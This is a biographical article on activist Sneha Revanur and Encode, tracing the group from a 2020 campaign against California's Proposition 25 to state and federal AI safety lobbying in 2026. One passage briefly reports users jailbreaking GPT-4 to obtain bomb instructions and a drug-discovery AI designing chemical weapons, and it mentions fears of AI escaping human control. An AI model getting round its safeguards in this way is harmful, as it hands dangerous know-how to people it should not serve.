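# Sneha Revanur: from teenage organizer to founder and leader of Encode

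## A ballot campaign and the founding of a youth network, 2020 to 2022

Sneha Revanur is an American activist and the founder and president of Encode, a nonprofit that lobbies for laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). She started the group as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. She is known mainly for starting so young and for Encode's part in the AI safety laws that California and New York have since passed. Her first campaign was over a California ballot measure about bail.

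Revanur grew up surrounded by the technology industry. Both her parents are software engineers and her older sister works in tech, she said in Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. People around her tended to assume that an app or a machine-learning model could fix any social problem. She thinks Encode Justice would not exist had she been born anywhere else. She assumed algorithms were neutral until she read a news story about court software.

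### The story about court software

The story was *Machine Bias*, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. Revanur came across it two or three years later. Metz traces Revanur's interest to it in her September 2021 report for CNN, *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, and Revanur has told other interviewers the same.

It was about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, into scores out of ten. None of the questions is about race, though one asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. Northpointe did not publish the formula.

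ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked who faced new charges over the next two years. The program was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it erred in opposite directions:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk rating | 44.9% | 23.5% |
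| Did reoffend, but had a lower-risk rating | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The top row shows the "twice as likely" figure that Revanur has cited ever since. The figure covers only false alarms, a detail that some retellings leave out.

Northpointe, whose software is now an equivant product, rejected the charge of bias outright. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the reporters had ignored base rates (the share of each group that reoffends) and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

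ProPublica's own numbers support a good part of both claims. In its answer to the company, ProPublica reported that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones went on to face new charges. Out of every 100 Black defendants, COMPAS rated about 59 higher risk, and about 37 of those (63%) reoffended. Out of every 100 white defendants, it rated about 35 higher risk, and a little over 20 of those (59%) reoffended. A judge therefore learns roughly the same thing from the label in either case, which was Northpointe's point. But 22 of the 49 Black defendants who did not reoffend had the label, compared with only 14 of the 61 white ones. As long as one group has a higher rearrest rate and the score is imperfect, a label that means the same thing for both groups will have uneven error rates.

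Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Even a well-calibrated system can contribute to jailing someone who would never have reoffended, and better engineering doesn't settle which point of view should take priority.

### Proposition 25

In 2020 Revanur learned that her own state was about to vote on something similar. Defendants in California can often leave jail before trial by posting bail, which the court generally returns if they appear. Those who can't afford the full amount can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically no more than a tenth of it, and those who can't afford the fee generally stay in jail. In 2018 the legislature passed a law, SB 10, to abolish this system. The bail industry forced a referendum, Proposition 25, in which voters would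 decide in November 2020 whether SB 10 should take effect.

In place of bail, SB 10 relied on pretrial risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely an accused person is to miss court or commit a new crime after release. *Proposition 25* (2020), the state's official analysis by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, describes tools that are simpler than COMPAS. They add up points for traits that research links to these outcomes, and the total sets the person's risk level. One tool adds points for being under 22 and for repeatedly failing to appear in court.

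Under SB 10, jails would have released people held for most misdemeanors within 12 hours, without scoring them. Staff would have assessed nearly everyone else within 36 hours. A low score would generally have led to release, and a medium score to release or detention under the local court's rules. People with high scores would have stayed in jail until arraignment, the first court hearing, where a judge would have taken over the decision.

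In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Prop 25*, opponents warned of "computer-based profiling" and supporters replied that judges, not algorithms, made the decisions. The supporters were right about decisions from arraignment onward, but before arraignment the risk score would have largely determined who was released.

The two camps did not divide by party or by attitude to prisons. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25* (2020) describes the original fight over SB 10 as pitting Democratic leaders against the bail industry, defense attorneys and some civil liberties advocates. By 2020, the Yes side included the Western Center on Law & Poverty and the president of Californians for Safety and Justice, while the bail companies, the Riverside County sheriff and the California NAACP were on the No side.

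Reformers mostly agreed that cash bail was unjust but disagreed about whether SB 10 was any better. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) made the civil rights case against the law. It argued that risk scores are based on arrests and convictions in a racially biased system, so they reproduce that bias while appearing scientific, and that whoever controls the tool can change the cutoff for release. Because judges could order detention without bail in nearly every felony case, the organization expected more people to be jailed before trial. The Legislative Analyst expected fewer, because many people who could not pay bail would go home.

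Bauters, who had campaigned for SB 10, answered in KPFA's *Reform groups and prison abolitionists diverge on California’s Prop 25* that voters should break the bail industry's political power first, because the law would then be easier to amend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position because it thought neither outcome would produce a fair system.

Proposition 25 lost by 9,358,226 votes (56.4%) to 7,232,380 (43.6%), according to the official count from the California Secretary of State (2020). Cash bail remained, and the No vote did not stop most California courts and counties from using risk scores as an aid, as they already did. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court sharply restricted the use of cash bail for defendants who cannot afford it.

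### The students' part, and the date of the founding

Revanur started the campaign with people she knew from Evergreen Valley High School and nearby schools. Metz counts 15 teenage volunteers besides her; Revanur has elsewhere mentioned ten friends, and 20 or 30 "kids". They held town hall events, wrote opinion pieces, ran phone banks and texted voters. The campaign also reached people outside California through Instagram. Mrudula Rapaka, a high school student in Virginia, started calling California voters after seeing Revanur's posts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*, a 2021 report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

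The Williams Record, the student newspaper at the college Revanur later attended, reported that she also partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California. Both opposed the law, and ACLU SoCal (2020) urged a No vote because the tools were "racially and socioeconomically biased" and because the law would expand police funding. The details of the partnership are less clear. Goodman, the affiliate's director of advocacy, thanked its volunteers in general when she reviewed the results after the election but did not mention Encode Justice, so the students were most likely one small group among many.

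The students' effect on the result is impossible to measure, but it can't have been large. The measure failed by more than 2.1 million votes, and the bail industry spent millions opposing it. In Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose and is where the students had their closest ties, 52.6% of voters supported it. Revanur joined the winning side and came out of the campaign with a team, but some later profiles overstate her role and come close to crediting her with the defeat.

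Accounts of the founding differ. Encode gives the date as July 2020, and Metz also writes that Revanur started Encode Justice that summer to fight the measure. The Williams Record reports that the victory in November inspired her and her peers to found the group. Revanur gave Drollette a fuller account that reconciles the two versions. From the summer until the election, she said, Encode Justice was "just a campaign focused on a single ballot measure", and after the win it became a formal organization with other projects. She similarly told the Williams Record that the team already existed and decided to "become an organization". July 2020 is therefore a sound date for the start of the group, and November for the decision to keep it going.

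### What she thought the danger was

Bail was only her example. Looking back in a 2026 interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Revanur said she had expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, a little at a time. The main risk, as she then saw it, was that the systems would not be good enough. People would overrate them and defer to them anyway, because it was efficient. (She now worries more that society underrates what AI can do.)

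One case in the COMPAS story supports this view better than the error rates do. Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools, had agreed to a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who created the software, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the score.

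New York State began piloting COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. The state did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not cover race.

Metz points out that the risk tools in American courts were not known to use AI at all. This helps Revanur's argument, even though her campaign was about AI, because if officials defer this readily to a score added up from a questionnaire, they will probably defer to something more impressive.

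The argument is weaker as a comparison, because showing that a risk score is biased does not show that it is worse than what it replaces. Judges working from instinct have biases too, and ProPublica itself reported that Virginia judges using a risk tool sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders it covered to alternatives to prison. Revanur granted part of this. She called cash bail unjust, and in Drage and McInerney's *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, a podcast episode from her high school years, she praised software that removes signs of race from case files. In the same episode, she said she did not foresee radically new harms from AI, only existing ones progressing further.

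She also claimed that young people had no organized voice on the subject. She told Drage and McInerney that she had found almost no youth involvement against Proposition 25 and "no organised pushback". She was wrong that there was no organized pushback, as the signatures on the ballot arguments show, but her claim about youth involvement is better supported. A year later, Metz thought Encode Justice might be the only youth group devoted to the dangers of AI. Young people also had something at stake, because pretrial tools count youth against a defendant. Revanur made this point on the podcast and added that the penalty fell hardest on young men of color.

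### Facial recognition, classrooms and Congress

After the election the group turned mainly to facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a person's identity. Revanur's objection was similar to her earlier one. The software misidentified Black women more often than other people, and police had already made wrongful arrests based on its matches. It had also misidentified Damilola Awofisayo, a student in Virginia who became Encode Justice's director of external affairs. A summer camp's system had matched her to another camper's photograph, so her ID card showed the wrong face.

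In February 2021, the Minneapolis city council banned police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, after members spoke at a public hearing. We Are Family Foundation's *Sneha Revanur*, a profile from one of the group's funders, credits her with having "directly contributed" to the ban. That is fair in the sense that members testified, but there is no sign that the students' testimony decided the vote. The Star's *US city passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021) notes that Minneapolis was following Portland, Boston and Alameda.

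In September 2021, Encode Justice ran a week of action with the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement to press for a state ban on facial recognition in schools. Kade Crockford, who directed the ACLU affiliate's technology program, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the students' tracking of legislation was "very sophisticated". Encode Justice members also worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State. In the summer of 2021, the executive board went to Washington, D.C., to meet Senate staff.

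Education was the other half of the program. Vidya Bharadwaj, the education director, emailed high school teachers and offered to speak to their classes over Zoom. She explained algorithmic bias to a computer science class in Mississippi using a model that estimates house prices and undervalues Black homes. Other lessons covered policing, health care and hiring. Revanur said in 2021 that the talks had reached more than 3,000 students.

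The network grew fast on very little money; one of its grants was for $5,000. In mid-2021 it had more than a dozen American chapters. By September, after a merger with a smaller student group called Data4Humanity, Revanur counted about 250 volunteers in more than 35 states and 25 countries. In *Kashyap*, an interview by Boston University's antiracism center, a chapter director later said the network had more than 40 chapters. These are the group's own figures, and they don't show how many volunteers were active.

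Early in 2022 Encode Justice contacted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was considering a set of principles called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Revanur advised on the principles. When the project stalled during a change of leadership, the students contacted senators and published an op-ed in The Hill with Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asking the nominee for director to resume it. The office released the Blueprint later that year. Revanur pointed out to Drollette that it was not enforceable, and she wanted regulations "with real teeth" to follow.

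## College, recognition and a change of mind about AI risk, 2022 to 2024

Revanur started at Williams, a small liberal arts college in Massachusetts, in the fall of 2022 and ran Encode Justice from campus. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first semester. A year later she was warning that people could lose control of AI, an idea she had dismissed when she arrived.

### Williams and Stanford

The Williams Record reported that she often spent her lunch breaks on Zoom meetings and phone calls about AI regulation. She also traveled a lot in her first semester, which was awkward at a college where, as she put it, "you have five people in your class". Her professors were understanding, and she said she had chosen Williams partly because she expected such support. She told Drollette that her friends' early view of her work was that she "skips class and goes to D.C. sometimes". She gave that interview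 from the college library, with a problem set to finish after the call.

She planned to major in political economy, go to law school and then work on tech policy. She also planned to hand Encode Justice to someone younger before long, so that it would stay "in the hands of a true young person", but she has not done so.

Instead, she moved from Williams to Stanford University, though sources disagree about when. She was certainly still at Williams in late 2023, when she spoke to Drollette. In May 2024, Encode Justice's biography of her described her as a Stanford student, but American Kahani's profile *AI With a Cause* called her a sophomore at Williams. In September 2025, the Los Angeles Times columnist Chabria called her a Stanford senior in *Tech bros hate this college student*. The simplest explanation is that she finished her second year at Williams and moved in the summer of 2024, and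 that Encode Justice updated its website a little early. She could have moved midway through her second year, but then the American Kahani profile would have been out of date.

At Stanford, she studied Symbolic Systems, a program that combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology. Encode's website still listed her as a student in November 2025. By the summer of 2026, her Encode biography said that she "studied" at Stanford. It does not mention a degree, so she may have graduated in 2026 or left without one.

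### A larger network and an open letter

Encode Justice grew quickly in these years. It counted about 250 volunteers in September 2021. In May 2023, Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI* put its membership at 600 high school and college students in 30 countries. The Williams Record also reported 600 that spring, but in 40 countries. A speaker biography for the SXSW festival gave 700 that summer, and TIME's September profile, reprinted on Encode Justice's *In the News* page, gave 800. Drollette's interview, published in January 2024, gave 900, and Encode later claimed 1,300.

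All these numbers come from the group itself, without a definition of a member, so they could include anyone from a chapter leader to someone who once filled in a form. The upward trend is still believable. Revanur did not take all the credit for it. She told Drollette that the group would never have had so much attention without the "explosion of interest" in AI, and that it had entered the field at exactly the right moment.

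On May 1, 2023, Encode Justice and nine other youth organizations sent an open letter to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They mainly asked for more young people on the boards that oversee AI or advise the government about it. They also called for concrete regulation and for officials to "improve technical literacy in government." Revanur told Politico that in congressional offices she nearly always met staff who handled judiciary or commerce issues, not technology specialists, and that state legislatures tended to be worse.

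The letter also announced a change of direction. Revanur said Encode Justice had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI" (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) but was now "pivoting". She said the group planned to endorse a candidate in the next presidential election and expected to do more direct action. She thought the risks of AI might justify "more confrontational" tactics than a letter.

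In July, Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a roundtable on AI with leaders of civil rights and advocacy groups. TIME's profile places the invitation "soon after" the letter, but the letter may not have prompted it. The White House science office, which took part in the roundtable, already knew Revanur from her work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Alondra Nelson, who led that project, told the Washington Post that the students had brought policy issues "to life" by describing facial recognition cameras in school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused them.

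The young people's main request was for seats on AI boards, but neither TIME nor the Post, both writing a few months after the letter, mentions any new ones. The Post also cautioned that prominence does not always bring influence. Many of the young activists it interviewed said the hard part was getting policymakers to take their input seriously.

### Prizes and nicknames

Politico published its article on the day of the letter, and the headline gave Revanur a nickname that is still used for her. The text more carefully called her the closest thing the emerging movement to rein in AI had to its own Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist who began her protests at 15. The Thomson Reuters Foundation had already opened its 2021 report on Encode Justice with the same comparison. Chabria later noted that the name is an insult or a compliment depending on one's politics.

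Revanur was the youngest person at the July roundtable, according to Encode Justice. Afterward she wrote on Twitter, "Never before has a young person had a voice in federal AI policy!" That was an exaggeration, since she had worked on the Blueprint herself the year before.

In September 2023, TIME included Revanur in the TIME100 AI, its first list of the 100 most influential people in the field. She was 18 and the youngest person on it. According to *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023), the magazine's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations down to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. They wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies working on the ethics of AI, and innovators applying it to social problems. Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, introduced Revanur as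 the leader of a youth movement who had recently met with the Biden administration. Her place on the list reflects the editors' judgment of who mattered in the debate, since they did not try to measure what any nominee had changed.

In January 2024 she attended the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, where Encode Justice says she was again the youngest participant. The group says she was also the youngest person on a list of 25 rising stars in technology by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. In December 2024 the BBC named her to its annual 100 Women list.

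### How she changed her mind

Revanur gave her fullest account of the change to Qureshi in May 2026. She said she had not grown up reading science fiction and for a long time was "fundamentally a capabilities sceptic", someone who doubted that AI would become very powerful. Friends who knew about her activism tried and failed to persuade her. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year of college, and she was soon using such models every day. The experience left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive I had been before".

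She told Qureshi that no specific argument had persuaded her. She now thinks that anyone following the trends in deep learning, the technique behind these models, could have predicted them. She hadn't, because she imagined the future in the wrong way. She decided that to avoid being surprised again, she would have to tolerate far more extrapolation and imagination than felt comfortable at first.

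In 2023, Politico gave a different turning point, tracing her "aha moment" to a New York Times story that February about a seductive and conniving chatbot. Both accounts could be true, since ChatGPT had been out for less than three months when the story appeared and she could easily have been using it already. But the Times story was about a chatbot's disturbing behavior, while her later account is about how capable the models were. Politico published its version within months of the events, whereas she gave hers three years later and may have simplified it, so daily use of ChatGPT is probably not the whole explanation.

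Her public statements from the time suggest a gradual shift. In the spring of 2023 she told The Williams Record that Encode Justice had widened its scope beyond bias, privacy and surveillance to social media and job losses. That September, TIME reported that she had noticed classmates using ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to breakup texts. By October, Encode Justice was writing to Congress about "potentially existential consequences" if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Around the same time she told Drollette that humanity could lose meaningful control of AI systems, and that the damage from acting too late might be "unrecoverable".

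ChatGPT gave Revanur good reason to drop her belief that AI would stay mediocre, because she could test that belief herself every day. It was much weaker evidence that AI will escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale. For those conclusions she had to extrapolate, as she admits, and rely on other people's findings.

She gave Drollette two examples. Users had "jailbroken" GPT-4, or got around its safeguards, to obtain instructions for making bombs. A repurposed drug-discovery AI had also designed tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. Both are reasons to worry about misuse, although someone would still have to make the chemicals. They are weaker support for her fear about control, since in both cases the AI did what a person asked.

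Revanur still worried about handing authority to unreliable systems, but by the end of 2023 she also feared that the systems would become too powerful for people to take that authority back.

### Present harms or future catastrophes

Revanur kept her old worry alongside the new one. She told Drollette that groups like hers were moving toward preparing for catastrophic threats "while at the same time not losing sight" of the problems people already faced. Some of her former allies wanted those existing problems to come first. On October 17, 2023, Human Rights Watch, which had also opposed Proposition 25, joined 86 other organizations in urging Congress to focus on the current impacts of AI, particularly on marginalized communities. A group could support that request without denying that future systems could be dangerous.

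Eight days later, Encode Justice published a letter to congressional leaders with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), urged lawmakers to "reject the false choice" between addressing documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. Its proposal for federal licenses was similar to one from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

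The licenses would cover general-purpose AI and narrower systems with high-risk uses, and the most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation, and for catastrophic risks such as loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction. A developer could not release an advanced system without showing that it was safe, fair and reliable and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A new federal body, modeled on the agency that regulates car safety, would run the scheme.

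This is the most concrete argument Revanur's group made on the question. Under such a scheme, one agency could check the same model for discrimination and for dangerous information about weapons, and a company could fail on either count. Supporters of the two causes would have reason to back the same bill.

In June 2024, Revanur made a different argument in *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy*, published in TIME. She put present-day discrimination and disinformation on the same scale as the possibility that an advanced system might advise a terrorist on building a bioweapon. Her main complaint was about who gets to decide. Until shortly before, departing OpenAI employees had risked losing their vested shares unless they promised never to criticize the company or disclose that promise. She also cited reports that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute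 access to their latest models before release, despite publicly promising to do so. If companies hide what they know, outsiders can't check for either kind of harm.

She complained in the same article that the field was "rife with factionalism" and offered AI 2030 as the alternative. Encode Justice had released this platform in May 2024, before an international AI summit in Seoul, with 22 recommendations for governments to adopt by 2030. They ranged from retraining workers and protecting basic rights to banning fully autonomous weapons and founding a global institute for AI safety. Supporters included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo and the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large American civil rights coalition. People from both sides of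 the argument were evidently willing to sign the same document, though a list of 22 recommendations is easier to support than a bill.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, makes the opposing case. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it argues that few people understand how much the AI industry's incentives conflict with the interests of working families. It partly blames the best-known accounts of AI risk, which concern existential threats or "technically framed bias" and are "often disconnected from people's material realities". It wants the fight to be about the power tech companies are gaining over everyday life.

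That objection applies to Revanur's first cause as well as her second, because a dispute over the error rates of a risk score is among the most technical arguments about bias. It applies less to her TIME article, where she attacks "a handful of powerful men in Silicon Valley" for deciding everyone's future without them, a view of power similar to the institute's.

They do differ on whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. The licensing letter says AI governance is "not zero-sum" but offers no evidence about attention, which is what worries the critics. A licensing agency can test for many harms at once, but a legislator with time for only one AI bill can't address them all, and neither can a network of student volunteers. Revanur faced this choice in 2024. According to CalMatters' legislative database, she testified that April and June on SB 1047, a California bill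 she supported that dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

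## Rebuilding Encode as a professional group, and her role today

Negotiating a bill takes a few people who know its text well, and a network of student volunteers is not much help with that. Over the next two years, Revanur replaced the network with a small lobbying organization that had a shorter name and about ten staff.

### Why she gave up the volunteers

Revanur explained the decision to Qureshi in May 2026. She said Encode Justice could mobilize people in a particular state or get many of them to call their member of Congress. But keeping unpaid high school and college students motivated took great effort, and she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". The group's early record supports her account. Much of what the students won was access and press coverage, and their 2023 open letter had no visible effect on who sat on the government's AI boards.

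She also no longer wanted to claim to speak for the public, because she said people's views on AI were "so diverse and oftentimes ill-formed" that she could not honestly do so. She would rather find groups that already have a firm view and let them make their own case. She gave the example of mothers who, as she put it, had lost their children to addictive AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner).

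In 2020 Revanur argued that young people had no organized voice on AI and set out to give them one. Her new approach makes it clearer whom each speaker represents. But Encode still decides which groups to invite, and grieving parents are no more typical of the public than student activists.

Qureshi suggested that grassroots organizing might suit the moment better, because the public is very angry about AI and many people think the big technology companies are out of control. On this view, a group with members all over the country should be able to do more than ever. The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that AI expertise circulates mostly among urban elites, and that advocates should tie AI to populist economic movements. Encode has moved away from grassroots organizing, and seven of its ten people are in Washington.

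The best evidence for mass organizing came after the interview. In November 2026, voters went against AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Lobbyists who can persuade a legislator to drop a clause can't negotiate with an electorate.

On the other hand, voters can easily approve or reject a data center in their county, while the details of a safety audit are too complicated for a ballot question. People who live near a planned data center also have an obvious stake and can vote. Encode Justice's members were students in dozens of countries, and many were too young to vote. Revanur was probably right to give up that network, but its problems are weak evidence of what a mass movement of adults could do.

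### A new name and a staff of ten

The group still used the name Encode Justice on its website in May 2024 and was using Encode there by November 2025. The exact date of the change is unclear, and so is when the group first paid anyone.

In 2026 Encode listed ten people. Revanur, the founder and president, works from San Francisco. The two co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, are in Washington. They probably began sharing the role that year, because in March Encode gave Gandhi the title while his biography still listed him as vice president of political affairs.

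Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, leads legal strategy and state policy. Seve Christian, who directs California policy from Sacramento, previously worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead staffer on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Jesse Rothman manages coalitions from Boston. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, used to advise the deputy secretary of commerce. The rest of the team is two policy advisers and an operations associate.

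It is harder to tell how Gandhi and Billen divide the top job. Both of their biographies mention the fight against federal preemption and a law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The law made it US policy that a launch must always require a deliberate act by the president. Revanur says Billen also runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies. Her own biography describes how she founded the group but not what she does there now. Her interviews suggest that she shapes its strategy and speaks for it in public while the directors run the campaigns.

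In 2023, Revanur planned to hand the group to someone younger before long. In the fall of 2026 she was still president, with no sign of a change in her role. The plan suited a youth network, whose president would eventually be too old for it, but it makes much less sense for an organization that employs a former clerk to two federal judges. Revanur could stay on because Encode had stopped being a youth group. She is in her early twenties and probably still one of the youngest people there.

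### How she builds support for a law

Revanur starts with people who already have a stake in AI. She told Qureshi about bereaved mothers, conservatives who think society is gambling away "the human spirit", and singers in Nashville and actors in Hollywood who want protection from voice cloning. These groups want different things, so a large part of the work is building trust between them. She said a partner who trusts Encode but dislikes a line in a bill will get on a call to ask about it, and will often change their mind.

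Encode could end up supporting whatever its partners want. To prevent this, it sets internal limits on what it will back and tells partners when a bill goes too far. When a partner brings a child-safety bill, for example, Calvin checks how it would affect free speech. These limits can keep Encode from backing bad bills, but they don't address Qureshi's other worry, that such a broad coalition may agree only on weak ones.

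Revanur chooses Encode's demands to deal with that. Encode looks for a safety measure that a couple of AI companies already take voluntarily and tries to make it law for the whole industry. Those companies can hardly call the measure impossible, and the law would keep their competitors from gaining by skipping it. Publishing safety plans was an early example.

She concedes that such a law changes little at first, since many of the companies were already writing the plans. She thinks the larger gain is that a state builds the capacity to regulate AI and can act quickly if the federal government doesn't. Encode therefore stays involved after a bill passes and tries to make sure the offices enforcing it have enough money and expertise.

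After one state passes a law, Encode asks the next for a stronger one. Revanur said that governors and legislators feel safer following a state that has already withstood the lobbying, and that the next law can go further. She gave the example of Illinois, whose 2026 law requires safety audits by outside bodies, a requirement that negotiators had dropped from California's law.

This method's weakness is that it is slow, because a group that starts from what companies already do can't get far ahead of them. Revanur thinks that within a year or two the risks could be high enough to need much tougher rules. She said Encode would be ready to ask for them, but she believes that being "too aggressive too soon" can make things worse. Many advocates expect the political will for such rules to come from a "warning shot", such as a disruptive cyberattack, but she hopes it can grow without one.

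### The fight over federal preemption

All of this depends on states being free to pass laws before the federal government does. Federal preemption, a national law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, would take that freedom away. Fighting preemption also suited a mixed coalition because, as Revanur pointed out, people with different goals find it much easier to oppose a common enemy than to support the same bill.

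In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said she had reached a deal on it with Senator Ted Cruz. According to *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, she abandoned the deal almost at once. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The newsletter's author had just complained in public that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight".

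Encode now says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Revanur was more modest with Qureshi, saying that Encode had contributed alongside allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, and that many of the moratorium's opponents would not have found each other without active coordination. Revanur's version is easier to believe, because it is hard to say who changed Senator Blackburn's mind in a day. Nashville's musicians are Blackburn's constituents, so a coalition that included them may well have influenced her.

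Opponents of state AI regulation kept trying to block it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so. By May 2026 Revanur was calling the current preemption fight Encode's third. She told Qureshi that industry groups, trade associations and the White House could not agree on how much to concede, and that they had offered nothing to satisfy any key part of her coalition.

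A more serious offer came about a week later, on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The 269-page draft also required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

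The draft's audit requirement could have split the coalition, because it offered people who worried mainly about catastrophic risk something that California's law did not. But the first reactions were hostile. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

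The draft did not become law, but other bills kept the idea behind it. By November, Obernolte and Trahan had a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also contained preemption language. In the Senate, Cruz was working on another bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), their plan would override state AI laws but also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

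That is a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Revanur had predicted something like it. She told Qureshi that strong state laws gave opponents of preemption leverage, because they would refuse any federal deal weaker than what they already had. But other things had also changed. Revanur herself said that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had persuaded many people that AI mattered. A better offer is also harder for the coalition to handle, because its members now have to agree on how much federal protection would be enough.

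Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The next day, Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with narrower preemption, although Trump would still have to sign it. The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December, so Encode was not the only group opposing preemption.

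### Her predictions for the midterms

Revanur told Qureshi in May that AI was the fastest-growing issue in American politics, but that voters would not yet choose between candidates based on it in the midterms. Hashim reached much the same conclusion after the election, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Some evidence counts against her prediction. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites in *The AI factions* (2026), 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice. The figure does not separate AI from data centers, and voters can call an issue major and still vote as they always would have. But Chow, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), found that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. Revanur had noticed the viral campaign ads against data centers and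 said that kitchen-table concerns had caught on first. Her prediction was about right for AI safety but too cautious for data centers.

Revanur was bolder about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates). The group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and had raised $125 million. She said super PACs like it looked more and more like a "paper tiger".

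She argued that political money works when the public already agrees with the message or when nobody is paying attention. She estimated that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, had won about 90% of its races in 2024, and she thought it succeeded because few voters care about crypto. Some of the same people were now behind Leading the Future, and she thought they were repeating the strategy on an issue voters did care about. Their attacks even seemed to be helping some candidates become better known and raise money.

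The first big test came in June, when Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how the attacks on Bores made him nationally known and how groups partly funded by Anthropic came to his aid. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

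Leading the Future had helped, or could at least claim to have helped, defeat one of the country's best-known AI regulators, which might make other legislators more wary of regulating AI. That counts against calling the super PAC a "paper tiger". But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the super PAC did not get an opponent of regulation instead. The result also fits Revanur's view that money can't simply buy elections, although most of the money wasted in this race came from supporters of regulation.

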